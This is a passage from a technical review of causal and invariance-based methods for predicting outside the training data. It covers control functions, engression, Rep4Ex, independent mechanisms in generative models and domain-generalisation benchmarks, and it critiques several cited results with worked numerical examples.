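| Least squares | 1.67X₁ − 0.33X₂ | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Causal function | X₁ | 2 | 2 |
| Boosted control function | 1.5X₁ − 0.5X₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distribution of the residual stays the same in every environment that differs from training only in Z, however large the difference. If Z moves the covariates in every direction, no combination of them is invariant, and the boosted control function equals f.

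The method needs Z for the training data but not for new patients. Z must be independent of V and the response's noise, and its effect on the covariates must be linear or at least follow a known form. As in anchor regression, Z may also have a direct linear effect on the response, provided that this effect can be written in terms of the covariates and V. The fitted f is then not the causal function, but the predictions are still valid for shifts in Z.

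Gnecco and colleagues prove that the boosted control function has the smallest worst-case error when shifts in Z can be strong enough. Their theorem also assumes that the candidate functions are determined by their values on the training support, the same condition Christiansen and colleagues needed. The method therefore handles confounding but relies on this assumption to predict outside the training support.

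The main simulation of the boosted control function makes that assumption easy to overlook. It had ten covariates, five exogenous variables and shifts in Z of up to ten times the training standard deviation. The boosted control function's error stayed nearly constant and was lower than that of the true causal function. But the true f was a decision tree, which is constant beyond its outermost splits, and it was estimated with a random forest, which extrapolates in the same way. A function that kept rising outside the training range would have been a harder test.

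Another test compared the boosted control function with ordinary gradient boosting at predicting house prices in 20,640 small areas of California. Both methods were trained in some parts of the state and tested in others, with latitude and longitude as Z. The boosted control function had a lower error in three of the splits, for example when trained in the north and tested in the south, and a similar error in the rest. Latitude could still affect prices through unmeasured features in a nonlinear way, which the model doesn't allow.

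### Engression: noise that reaches beyond the data

The usual regression model adds noise after applying the function, as in Y = g(X) + η. Shen and Meinshausen study the *pre-additive* model, Y = g(X + η), which adds noise to the input. The noise can push the input of a data point at the edge of the training range slightly past that edge, so its outcome gives information about g there.

For an example, let g(u) = u² for u ≥ 0, let η be uniform between −1 and 1, and suppose that the training covariates lie between 1 and 2. We can recover g beyond 2 in three steps:

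1. The noise has median zero and g is increasing, so the median response at x is g(x). This gives g between 1 and 2.
2. At x = 1.5, the 75th percentile of the responses is 2² = 4, which is also the median at x = 2. The 75th percentile of the noise must therefore be 0.5.
3. At x = 2, the 75th percentile of the responses is 6.25. Since the noise there has the same distribution, g(2.5) = 6.25.

The largest responses extend this to g(3) = 9. Linear extrapolation from x = 2, where the slope is 4, would give 8. Beyond 3, the data contain no information about g. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, in general, g is identified up to the edge of the support plus the largest value of the noise, so noisier data allow extrapolation further out. If the noise is unbounded, g is identified everywhere, although a finite sample still contains only bounded noise.

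The method needs the whole distribution of responses, because the median alone would only give step 1. *Engression* trains a neural network g(x, ξ) that turns a covariate and a random draw into a response. It minimises

average |Y − g(X, ξ)| − ½ × average |g(X, ξ) − g(X, ξ′)|,

where ξ and ξ′ are independent draws. The first term rewards generated responses that are close to the real ones. On its own, it would make the network return the median every time, so the second term rewards spread.

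The guarantee is weaker for averages than for medians. At x = 3, half of all patients have X + η above 3, and g is unknown there, so the mean response isn't determined. With bounded noise, the mean is undetermined to some extent at every point outside the support. If g is increasing with a slope of at most L, the means of two models that fit the training data can differ by up to L one unit beyond the support. Engression reduces this maximum difference to L/4 in this example.

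The analyst can partly check where the noise enters. In the example, the middle half of responses has a spread of 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, because g is steeper there. If the noise entered after the function, the two spreads would be equal, and the analyst could learn nothing from them about g outside the range of the training data. But the analyst can't tell from the training data whether the pre-additive model still holds outside that range.

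Shen and Meinshausen analyse what happens when the pre-additive model is wrong. In their example, the true function is quadratic, noise is added after the function is applied, and only two covariate values are observed. Engression then converges to the straight line through the average outcomes at those two values, while least squares with a quadratic function has no unique solution. When the pre-additive model is right, their error bound for the coefficients shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes eight times as many observations.

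In an application to air pollution, engression and least squares were both used to train neural networks on the lowest quarter of hydrocarbon readings and predict nitrogen oxides at higher ones. Engression predicted well for some distance beyond the training range, then began to diverge from the data. Least squares with the same networks gave widely different predictions depending on the random starting values and the number of layers, so the training data constrained an ordinary network very little at these higher readings. We can't tell from one pair of pollutants how common pre-additive noise is.

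Engression doesn't handle hidden confounding, because η must be independent of X. The fitted function is therefore causal only if the covariates are exogenous. In the linear kidney example, engression would learn hospital A's regression line (slope −0.5) and extend it. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) applies the same idea to the response under an intervention on a treatment, in a setting with measured covariates. If that response follows a pre-additive model with an increasing or decreasing function, the method can recover its median for treatment levels outside the training range.

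A target can also lie outside the support when each covariate is within its training range. Suppose training patients take one of two drugs but never both, and let x₁ and x₂ be the doses. The functions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ agree for all of these patients but differ for anyone who takes both drugs. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies this case, using training data in which only one covariate at a time is nonzero. It again places the noise inside the nonlinear functions, and shows when the distributions for single covariates determine the response to combinations.

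### Extrapolating to new actions

Noise before a nonlinear function can also help when there is hidden confounding, if an exogenous variable is available. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) studies a version of this task called Rep4Ex. An exogenous action, such as a drug dose, has a linear effect on hidden features of the patient. These features produce the observed covariates, such as a medical image, and affect the response nonlinearly. The aim is to predict the average response to an action outside the training range.

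Suppose a dose a produces the feature F = a + V, where V is standard normal, and the training doses go up to 1. At a dose of 3, the feature averages 3. About 2.3% of patients on a dose of 1 also have a feature above 3, because their V exceeds 2. Since V can take any value, every feature value that can occur at the new dose can also occur in training. Predicting the response therefore doesn't require assuming how the response curve continues, even though the new dose is outside the training range. However, the relevant training data quickly become scarce as the new dose increases. For a dose of 5, only about one in 30,000 patients on a dose of 1 has a feature above 5.

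The analyst first has to find the feature. Rep4Ex learns a representation of the covariates, with the constraint that the representation's average is a linear function of the action. The feature F and 2F + 1 both satisfy this constraint, but F³ doesn't, because its average at dose a is a³ + 3a. Under the paper's assumptions, the constraint identifies a single feature up to scale and origin. If there are several features, they may also be mixed linearly. This is enough because the later steps give the same prediction for F and 2F + 1.

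The second step uses a control function. Because V may be correlated with the response's noise, the analyst estimates the average response as the sum of a function of F and a function of V. To predict the response to a new dose a*, the analyst averages the first function over a* + V. The second function averages to zero because the action is independent of V.

The third impossibility result shows why a restriction such as the linear effect of the action is needed. Without it, we couldn't predict where a dose of 3 would move the feature. The paper's synthetic experiments support the theory, but they can't show whether real actions have linear effects on hidden features. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) points out that Rep4Ex also requires the covariates to be an exact function of the features. Its own method allows noisy covariates,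 but it is designed for interventions on the features themselves instead of on the action.

The table compares the assumptions that each method needs to predict beyond the training range.

| Method | Function | Noise | What must be exogenous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NILE | Smooth inside the training range, straight outside | Added after the function; may be correlated with the covariates | The instrument |
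| Control function | Determined by its values on the training support | Its average depends on V in the same way in all environments | The instrument |
| Boosted control function | The same, but the causal function need not be identified | Noise and V have the same joint distribution in all environments | The variable that shifts the covariates |
| Engression | Strictly increasing or decreasing near the edge of the support | Added before the function, with the same distribution at every covariate value | The covariates |
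| Rep4Ex | Any shape in the hidden features, which respond linearly to the action | The features vary over all values at every action | The action |

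## Can a generative model be changed one part at a time?

The generator in generative invariance consists of the distribution of blood pressure and the step from blood pressure to eGFR. The analyst replaces the distribution with hospital C's and keeps the step to eGFR. This assumes that mechanisms can change separately, which is called the *principle of independent mechanisms*. If each part of a model matches one mechanism, an analyst can replace one part and reuse the others in an environment without training data.

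In the kidney example, blood pressure links the two parts, and the hospitals measure it. An image-generating network turns random numbers into a picture through many hidden layers, but nobody measures what should pass between them. The network can fit the training images perfectly and still divide the process in the wrong place.

### Different parts, same data

Suppose salt raises the average blood pressure of a hospital's patients by 12 mmHg, but we know neither how much salt they eat nor how much each gram raises it. They could eat 4 grams at 3 mmHg per gram, or 6 grams at 2 mmHg per gram. If everyone halves their intake, the effect falls to 6 mmHg in both cases. If everyone eats 2 grams less, it falls to 6 mmHg in the first case and 8 mmHg in the second. So a model that splits the 12 mmHg incorrectly between intake and effect per gram can still predict the results of some changes correctly,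 but not others.

Besserve, Sun and colleagues, in *A theory of independent mechanisms for extrapolation in generative models*, study this problem for models with two steps,

V = f₁(Z) and X = f₂(V),

where Z is a random input and only X is observed. They choose a group of invertible transformations, apply each one to f₁ while f₂ stays fixed, and collect the resulting distributions of X. A learned model extrapolates correctly, by their definition, if it gives the same collection as the true model.

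The definition can be too lenient because it compares collections of changes rather than individual changes. If we may add or subtract any amount of salt, both versions of the salt example can produce every possible effect, so they count as equivalent even though they predict different effects from subtracting 2 grams.

The main example is a toy generator of faces. Its first step places two dots, and its second draws an eye at each dot. Stretching the first step horizontally moves the eyes apart without making them wider. A model that mixes position and shape in both steps could draw the same training faces, but stretching one step would distort the eyes.

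The calculation is simpler if we describe an image as a sum of waves with different frequencies. The strength of each frequency in the output is then the product of its strengths in the two steps. Stretching the first step rearranges that step's frequencies. The table shows an invented example with four frequencies, where b is the first step and a is the second.

| Model | b | a | Output | Output after rearranging b | Ratio |
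| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True parts | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 4, 16 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 |
| Strength split equally | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 1, 4, 4, 16 | 2, 8, 2, 8 | 1.85 |
| Everything in the first step | 1, 4, 4, 16 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 4, 4, 16 | 4, 16, 1, 4 | 1 |

All three models produce the same output before the change and different outputs after it. The last column is Besserve and colleagues' measure of independence, the *spectral density ratio*:

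average of a²b² / (average of a² × average of b²).

The ratio is the output's power divided by its average power over all possible rearrangements of b. A ratio above 1 means that the two steps tend to be strong at the same frequencies. In the toy face generator, the true parts have a ratio of 1 as long as the eyes are small enough not to overlap.

A model can have a ratio of 1 even if its parts are wrong, as the last row shows. Any model with a constant second step has that ratio, because all the modelling happens in the first step.

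### How training can make the parts dependent

Neural networks usually learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example or small batch. Take one frequency with a = 4 and b = 1 in the true model. Since only the product matters, a = 2 and b = 2 fit equally well. If r is the current error, c − ab for an observed value c, a training step of size λ multiplies a² − b² by

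1 − 4λ²r².

Noise in the data keeps r away from zero even when the average fit is perfect, so a and b drift towards equal size. With a noise variance of 1 and λ = 0.01, a² − b² halves about every 1,700 steps. Once a and b are equal in size at every frequency, the model has the equal split in the second row of the table. Without noise and with very small steps, a² − b² would stay constant.

The direction of the drift depends on the algorithm. When Besserve and colleagues tried a variant that updates a before it calculates the change in b, the parameters moved towards a different solution.

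Their remedy alternates ordinary training steps with steps that move the ratio towards 1. They tested it in 200 simulations, starting near the true parts. Ordinary training eventually raised the ratio well above 1, while the remedy kept it close to 1 and brought the parts closer to the truth. But after very many steps, the parts moved away from the truth again. They suggest that training may need further constraints, which is plausible because many wrong models also have a ratio of 1.

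The remedy also assumes that the real mechanisms are independent. If wide-set eyes are usually wider too, a model that changes only the distance between the eyes will generate faces unlike those in the new population. And if the true parts are strong at the same frequencies, pushing the ratio towards 1 moves the model away from those parts.

### Stretching faces

Besserve and colleagues applied these ideas to networks trained on photographs of celebrities. One was a *variational autoencoder*, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder turns such numbers back into an image. They stretched all the feature maps in one decoder layer by a factor of 1.5 and left the other layers alone.

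In an intermediate layer, this moved the eyes apart and mostly preserved their width, as in the toy example. In a finer layer, it caused slight vertical artefacts, which got worse after another 40,000 training steps. Adding the remedy during training limited this. The intermediate layer may have suffered less because it has more channels, which could make it harder for any single channel to drift.

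The test for deterioration compared each altered face with a copy of the original that had simply been stretched. This standard is questionable because stretching also widens the eyes. A model that moved the eyes apart without widening them would be right according to the theory but would still differ from the copy. The test shows how tidy the altered images look, but it can't show whether they predict anything, because there were no photographs of the same people after a real change.

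The ratio was usually close to 1 in the decoder and varied much more in the encoder. This fits the theory, which predicts that steps are independent in the causal direction but not in reverse. In another demonstration, changing the sign of the weights that connect hair features to the output colours made the hair pink without changing the haircut. This required first finding the relevant features in the network, but no labelled images of pink hair.

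### When one target image is enough

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, consider a predictor that meets a single image from outside the training support. Their model is

image = g(c, s) and label = h(c),

where g is invertible. The *invariant variable* c determines the label, for example which animal is in the picture, and its value in the target also occurs in training. The *changing variable* s, such as the camera angle or the background, may lie outside its training range. Kong and colleagues call this a minimal change, because only s leaves the support and s doesn't affect the label.

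Generative invariance needs a group of target patients, but here one image can be enough because the change is irrelevant to the answer. A shift in blood pressure would be relevant, since blood pressure affects eGFR.

In a *dense* shift, s can change every pixel. Kong and colleagues then require c to have finitely many values and s to stay close to its training range. If D is the smallest distance, at the edge of that range, between images with the target's c and images with any other c, and J limits how fast images change as s changes, then s may be at most

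D / (2J)

outside the range. Suppose the images of cats and dogs at the edge are at least 12 units apart, and turning the camera by one degree moves an image by at most 0.2 units. The limit is then 30 degrees. At that angle the image of a cat has moved at most 6 units, so explaining it as a dog would require a turn of at least 30 degrees as well. If images change three times as fast, the limit falls to 10 degrees. Smoothness therefore determines how far the method can extrapolate.

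The paper defines J as a limit that holds on the training support, but its proof also applies J along the path from the support to the target. The proof therefore requires the images to stay smooth outside the support, which can't be checked from the training images. The same problem arises with curves that bend beyond the training range.

In a *sparse* shift, s changes only some of the pixels, such as the background behind a cow. s can then move any distance, and c can be continuous. The unaffected pixels must still determine c, so the method can't recover the digit if damage to the top stroke of a 7 makes it look like a 1. The unaffected pixels must also depend on one another strongly enough for the model to recognise them as a unit, because their position can differ from image to image.

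The training objective has three parts:

1. The model must reproduce the distribution of the training images.
2. It assigns the target image the most probable value of c, which pulls the estimate towards values known from training.
3. For dense shifts, it must explain the target image with the smallest possible departure of s from its training range.

If s also affects the label, the model may recover c correctly and still predict the wrong label. If the target contains an animal that never occurred in training, the second part of the objective pushes the model towards a familiar animal.

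Kong and colleagues added pieces of this objective to existing methods that adapt a classifier to test images. They extended *MAE-TTT*, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of the test image, with steps that make its classifications more confident. They extended *TeSLA* with limits on how much the network may change. The tests used standard photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

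| Test | Comparison method | Accuracy without the addition | Accuracy with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated dense shifts | Trained on source data only | 45–59% | 69–78% |
| Simulated sparse shifts | Trained on source data only | 52–56% | 70–76% |
| ImageNet-C | MAE-TTT | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet100-C | MAE-TTT | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C | TeSLA | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | TeSLA | 61.8% | 62.2% |
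| ImageNet-C | TeSLA | 45.0% | 45.6% |

In the simulations, "with the addition" means the full method. Its accuracy is well above the baseline's but far from the certainty that the theorems guarantee for a perfectly estimated model. Accuracy didn't fall with distance for either kind of shift at the three distances that Kong and colleagues tested for both, so these simulations don't clearly show the predicted difference. Each accuracy is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, because it comes from 50 target samples.

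For MAE-TTT on ImageNet-C, the paper reports an average of 45.9%, but the 15 results in the same row average 43.3%, so the improvement is larger than it appears. However, accuracy fell by about 10 points for motion blur and zoom blur, both of which affect the whole image. Confidence may be a poor substitute for the probability of c, because a classifier can become more confident in a wrong answer.

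A better test of the distinction between dense and sparse shifts varied the strength of the noise and the size of the noisy area in small photographs. With TENT, an existing adaptation method, errors rose sharply with the strength of the noise when it covered a large area, but hardly changed when it covered a small one.

### Symmetries instead of environments

Another approach is to assume in advance which changes are irrelevant. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, give a network a list of transformations, such as rotating an image or reordering a sequence. The network must ignore each transformation unless doing so conflicts with the training data. If all the training photographs are upright, ignoring rotation doesn't conflict with them, so the network treats rotation as irrelevant.

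They justify this by supposing that people avoid unnecessary effort when collecting data, so whoever assembled the photographs varied what matters for the labels and didn't bother to vary the rest. Under this assumption, a lack of variation is evidence that a transformation is irrelevant. Methods such as invariant causal prediction instead need data from several environments to identify what can be ignored.

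For example, let x₁ and x₂ be the doses of a drug on two days, and suppose that their order may not matter. Averaging the weights of a linear predictor over both orders makes them equal, so the predictor depends only on the total x₁ + x₂. The difference x₁ − x₂ carries all the information about order. The network can use both the total and the difference, but the method penalises it for using the difference. With several transformations, the method ranks such combinations of inputs by how many transformations leave them unchanged.

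This fails if order matters but the training data don't show it. Suppose only the first day's dose works, lowering blood pressure by 1 mmHg per milligram, and the training hospital always halves the dose on the second day. A patient who gets 20 mg and then 10 mg has a 20 mmHg fall in blood pressure. A predictor that uses two thirds of the total dose fits the training data perfectly, so the data don't contradict the symmetry. In a hospital that gives 10 mg first and 20 mg second, it predicts a fall of 20 mmHg, but the true fall is 10 mmHg.

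The method can miss an effect that is visible in the training data, because Mouli and Ribeiro choose the strongest penalty that keeps validation accuracy within 5% of the best. If order matters for only a few patients in training, the method may ignore it, and its predictions will be less accurate in a hospital where such patients are common.

The transformations can also interfere with each other. In one test, the network had to predict how far an image had been rotated, regardless of any horizontal shift. It was strictly invariant to horizontal shifts and was 100% accurate in training, but only 75% accurate on test images that had been shifted and then rotated. Rotating by 90 degrees turns a horizontal shift into a vertical one, and the network wasn't invariant to vertical shifts. The theory therefore requires that undoing a relevant transformation, applying an irrelevant one and redoing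 the relevant one always amounts to another irrelevant transformation. Rotations and changes of colour satisfy this.

Mouli and Ribeiro tested the method on 12 tasks with digits and sequences that met this condition. In one task, the training digits were upright and varied in colour, while the test digits were also rotated and flipped. The network had to name both the digit and the colour arrangement. Ordinary networks failed whenever the test required an invariance that the training data didn't show. Networks with every symmetry built in failed whenever one of the transformations affected the label. The new method did well in both situations, but in every task the list of transformations included the relevant ones.

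### Combining changes

Independent parts should also make it possible to predict the combined effect of two changes after seeing each one separately. Handling new combinations of familiar components is called *compositional generalisation*. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as an intervention that produces combinations with zero probability in training.

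Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, derive a formula for this from independent mechanisms. Let P₀ be the distribution without treatment, and P₁ and P₂ the distributions under each of two drugs. If drug 1 changes only blood pressure, and drug 2 changes only how the kidneys respond to it, the distribution under both drugs is

P₁ × P₂ / P₀,

rescaled if necessary so that it adds up to one.

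Suppose half of untreated patients have high blood pressure and 40% of those have impaired kidneys, so 20% of patients have both problems. Drug 1 reduces the share with high blood pressure to 20%, which leaves 8% with both. Drug 2 halves the kidney risk, which leaves 10% with both. The formula gives 0.08 × 0.10 / 0.20 = 4% for the two drugs together. If drug 1 cancels the protection from drug 2, the true figure is 8%, but the formula still gives 4%.

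Even a correct formula can be hard to use with a *diffusion model*, which generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Each step uses the *score*, the direction in which the logarithm of the probability density rises fastest. The simplest way to model two drugs given together is to add the scores for each drug and subtract the score for no treatment. This is correct for data without noise but generally wrong at intermediate noise levels. For example, if the distributions are normal with mean zero and the variance is 2 for each drug and 4 without treatment, the correct combined variance is 1.33, but one standard version of the procedure gives 1.

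Researchers have developed corrections for this error, but Soiffer and colleagues argue that errors in the learned scores are often worse. Suppose each of ten drugs shifts a different measurement by 3 standard deviations. Patients who take all ten lie, on average, 9 standard deviations from the nearest training group. The model needs accurate scores there but was trained on almost no data nearby. In Soiffer and colleagues' experiments, a popular correction made these errors worse. They conjecture that in some such settings, no technique applied only during generation can sample efficiently from an ordinary diffusion model.

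Combining models can still work in favourable cases. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that models trained on images of one object at a given location can together generate several objects at chosen locations, even though no single model was trained on such images. This probably requires each model's score in one region to depend little on the rest of the image.

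Giving a network separate inputs isn't enough to make its internal parts separate. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) studies networks that draw a bright spot at given horizontal and vertical coordinates. Given a new pair of coordinates, the networks tended to superimpose pieces of training images instead of drawing one spot at the new location.

*SEDGE* (2026) builds more structure into the model by learning a graph that links concepts in the text to concepts in the image. The paper reports that, for unusual requests such as "a peacock eating ice cream", its 1.6-billion-parameter model followed the description more faithfully than the 20-billion-parameter QwenImage and about as well as GPT5.2. It is hard to tell how much of this is extrapolation, because the image generator the model builds on may have been trained on similar scenes.

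## Do these methods make learned predictors more robust on real data?

In SPRINT, generative invariance had a 10% lower median error than least squares, but this was one small test by the method's developers. Independent comparisons across many datasets mostly cover methods that machine learning researchers designed for domain generalisation, which change what a model minimises in training. In the table, R is the average loss, or prediction error, in one training environment.

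| Method | What it minimises |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) | The average loss over the pooled data |
| Group DRO | The largest R |
| V-REx, a form of risk extrapolation (REx) | The sum of all R plus a multiple of their variance |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | The sum of all R, using only representations for which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment |

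A *representation* is a transformation of the covariates, such as the output of a neural network's inner layers. V-REx and IRM both assume that a relationship that looks the same in every training environment will also hold in a new one.

If a hidden confounder changes between environments, all four methods can return the same predictor. In one version of the kidney example, people near hospital B eat less salt, so their noise term averages 3 points higher. The regression line is then 140 − 0.5X in both hospitals, with an error of 82 in both. No other line has a lower error in either hospital, so ordinary training, group DRO and IRM all return this one. V-REx does too, because the error is the same in both hospitals and there is no variance to penalise. If blood pressure in hospital C is higher only because its doctors prescribe differently, all four methods predict a mean eGFR of 60 when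 the true mean is 66.

More often, a changing confounder gives each hospital a different regression line, so the covariates have no invariant relationship with the response for these methods to find.

### Causal covariates against all covariates

Nastl and Hardt (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024) tested whether models that use only causes of the outcome work better in new environments. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they chose a small set of "causal" covariates, which almost certainly influence the outcome, and a larger set of "arguably causal" ones. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 covariates were causal, including education and former smoking. Obesity and diet were among the 17 arguably causal ones, because a diabetes diagnosis can also change them.

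| Finding | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Using all covariates gave the highest accuracy in both old and new environments, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal covariates mostly predicted the most common outcome | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in new environments with all covariates than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding effects of the outcome to the causal covariates raised accuracy in new environments | 5 of 5 |
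| IRM, REx or one of three related methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal covariates | 0 of 8 |
| Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause | 1 of 6 |

The comparison partly reflects how much information each model has. For hospital mortality, the causal set has 5 covariates and the full set has 7,491. In addition, the theoretical guarantee is for the complete set of direct causes, and a deliberately cautious selection will usually leave some out. But Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of covariates per task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set.

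The exceptions were all in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether students answer a question correctly. Every subset that beat the full set left out the skill the question tests, which is clearly a cause of the outcome. This could happen if the relationship between skill and correct answers differs between environments, but Nastl and Hardt leave the explanation open.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal covariates in these datasets have an unstable relationship with the outcome, while some non-causal covariates have a stable one. The paper concludes that the experiments show that the assumptions of causal generalisation don't hold in these data, but don't test what happens when those assumptions do hold. Nastl and Hardt had drawn a similar conclusion. In their simulations, causal covariates gave the best accuracy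 only after a strong shift.

They also suggest that ordinary training does well because, if each environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the covariates, but it can fail if they also depend on the outcome. For example, 60% of people with the same covariates might have the outcome in one environment and only 40% in another, which would change the best prediction for them.

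### How large must the shift be?

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example without hidden confounding that shows when causal knowledge pays off. X₁ and X₂ cause Y, and X₃ and X₄ are effects of Y:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, X₃ = Y + noise, X₄ = Y + noise.

All noise terms are independent with variance 1. The two training environments differ only in the mean of X₁. In the target, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an added shift of t, while X₄ depends on Y as before.

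| Covariates used | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 2 | Error at t = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.78 | 2.11 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁ and X₂, the direct causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ only | 2 | 6 | 18 |

The model with all four covariates is the best for shifts below about 1.2, and it beats the model with the direct causes up to about 2.4. IRM, V-REx and group DRO all return this model because it is already optimal in both training environments. Invariant causal prediction returns only X₁, the worst choice in the table, because every subset that contains X₁ passes its test and X₁ is the only covariate they all share. The result is correct in that X₁ does cause Y, but X₁ alone predicts Y poorly when X₂ shifts.

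The best choice after a large shift is X₁, X₂ and X₄, but we can't tell from the training data that X₄ will remain stable and X₃ won't. Kostin and colleagues therefore use a few target responses to choose among models trained on different subsets. Their procedure discards models that are clearly worse than one trained on the target data alone, then combines the remaining models and discards those too far from the combination.

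If the target errors of two candidate models differ by Δ, choosing the better one takes a number of target responses proportional to 1/Δ, plus a minimum that grows with the number of covariates. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can choose reliably with fewer than on the order of 1/Δ responses. Large shifts make the choice easier because they make the unstable models much worse. In a simulation of the example with only four target responses, the procedure did worse than the stable model at medium shifts but found it at large ones. With eight responses, the gap at medium shifts was much smaller.

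### Is hidden confounding to blame?

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that hidden confounding explains both the good performance of ordinary training and the benefit of using all covariates. They start with a simulation in which the mean of a hidden confounder differs between environments. Y rises with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives the opposite trend. IRM, V-REx and group DRO produce a similar error.

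The same thing happens if two hospitals have mean pressures of 120 and 160, a variance of 200 and a slope of −0.5 in each, and some hidden difference between their patients gives them mean eGFRs of 60 and 80. The pooled slope is then +0.17. Adding each hospital's mean pressure μ as a second covariate gives the prediction

μ − 0.5X,

which is exactly right for both hospitals. Reddy and colleagues do this with several *environment summaries*, such as the mean, standard deviation and quantiles of X, as stand-ins for the hidden confounder. In their simulation, the summaries recovered the correct direction of the relationship. An additional covariate that carried information about the confounder improved the predictions further.

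With the mean as the only summary, this is Mundlak's regression again. It predicts well only if the target follows the pattern between the training environments. In a hospital with a mean pressure of 140, the formula predicts a mean eGFR of 70. Data from only two training hospitals can't confirm that pattern. The analyst also needs unlabelled data from the target to calculate its summaries.

The theory uses *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero only if they are independent. Let E be the environment label, φ the representation and Ŷ the prediction. Reddy and colleagues claim that if a hidden confounder affects both the covariates and the response, and either the covariates cause the response or the reverse, then

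I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right is the information about the response within environments, and the last is the information that the final prediction fails to use. They therefore recommend learning relationships specific to each environment instead of one invariant relationship.

But the formula isn't generally true. Its proof for the case where covariates cause the response assumes that I(φ; E | Y) − I(φ; E) is at least zero and that I(Y; E | φ) − I(Y; E) is at most zero. These two differences are always equal, so both assumptions can hold only if both differences are zero. This matters in the example of the two hospitals with opposite trends, where blood pressure is informative within each hospital but much less so for a predictor that doesn't know which hospital a patient comes from.

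### What the benchmark data show

To look for hidden confounding in real data, Reddy and colleagues measured shifts in eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data. They found changes in the distribution of the covariates, of the response, and of each given the other. A shift in the response given the covariates, called *concept shift*, matters most for prediction. They estimated it at between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the datasets. These values are impossible because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most one bit of information. For hospital readmission, their other three estimates imply a concept shift of 0.08 instead of the reported 2.03.

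Even accurate estimates wouldn't show that a hidden confounder caused a concept shift. Reddy and colleagues note that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. These differences change how household income affects the outcome, which produces a concept shift even if every relevant variable is observed.

They also compared five methods using Nastl and Hardt's three sets of covariates. The table gives average percentage accuracy in new environments. XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and the neural network both use ordinary training.

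| Method | Causal covariates | Arguably causal covariates | All covariates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding covariates that may well be causes. Adding the remaining covariates lowers accuracy for three of the five methods and raises it by only 0.3 points for XGBoost. These averages are therefore weak evidence that clearly non-causal covariates help.

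The accuracies of IRM and V-REx may be low partly because they are averaged over five random choices of hyperparameters instead of using tuned values. The order is the same in slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*, where accuracy in new environments is 80.9% for the neural network, 79.6% for group DRO and 65.5% for IRM.

Methods with a larger difference between the two terms in the formula were more accurate, and XGBoost had both the largest difference and the highest accuracy. But none of the five methods was designed to learn a separate relationship for each environment, so this correlation doesn't test the recommendation directly. The measurements also used different kinds of representation for XGBoost and the neural networks.

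The argument for informative covariates is more convincing. A covariate that carries information about the hidden confounder adds information about the response within each environment. Reddy and colleagues argue that it also reduces concept shift, although their proof relies on a step that they say "usually" holds. In simulations, adding such covariates steadily lowered the prediction error. However, an ordinary predictor makes only partial use of them, as with the questionnaire in the two-diet example.

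### No single constraint suits every shift

The results are also mixed because different shifts require different kinds of invariance. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study attributes that affect an image but don't cause its label, such as the colour of a digit. They prove that no fixed independence constraint is correct for every relationship between such an attribute and the label.

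Suppose a network diagnoses a lung disease from X-rays, and each type of scanner leaves traces in the image. If doctors choose the scanner according to how ill the patient is, the disease affects which scanner is used. A network that must ignore everything associated with the scanner then loses information about the disease. Its representation should be required to be unrelated to the scanner only among patients with the same diagnosis.

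Now suppose that air pollution in one region causes the disease, and that hospitals there use a particular scanner. Other causes of the disease that are visible in the image, such as damage from smoking, are equally common there and in a region with clean air. But among patients with the disease, those from the clean region are more likely to have such damage, because pollution didn't cause their illness. Requiring independence from the scanner among patients with the same diagnosis would remove useful information, while requiring it among all patients would be correct.

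Kaur and colleagues tested this on images of digits in which the colour, the rotation or both changed between environments. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 50.

| Method | What it makes independent of the environment | Colour | Rotation | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
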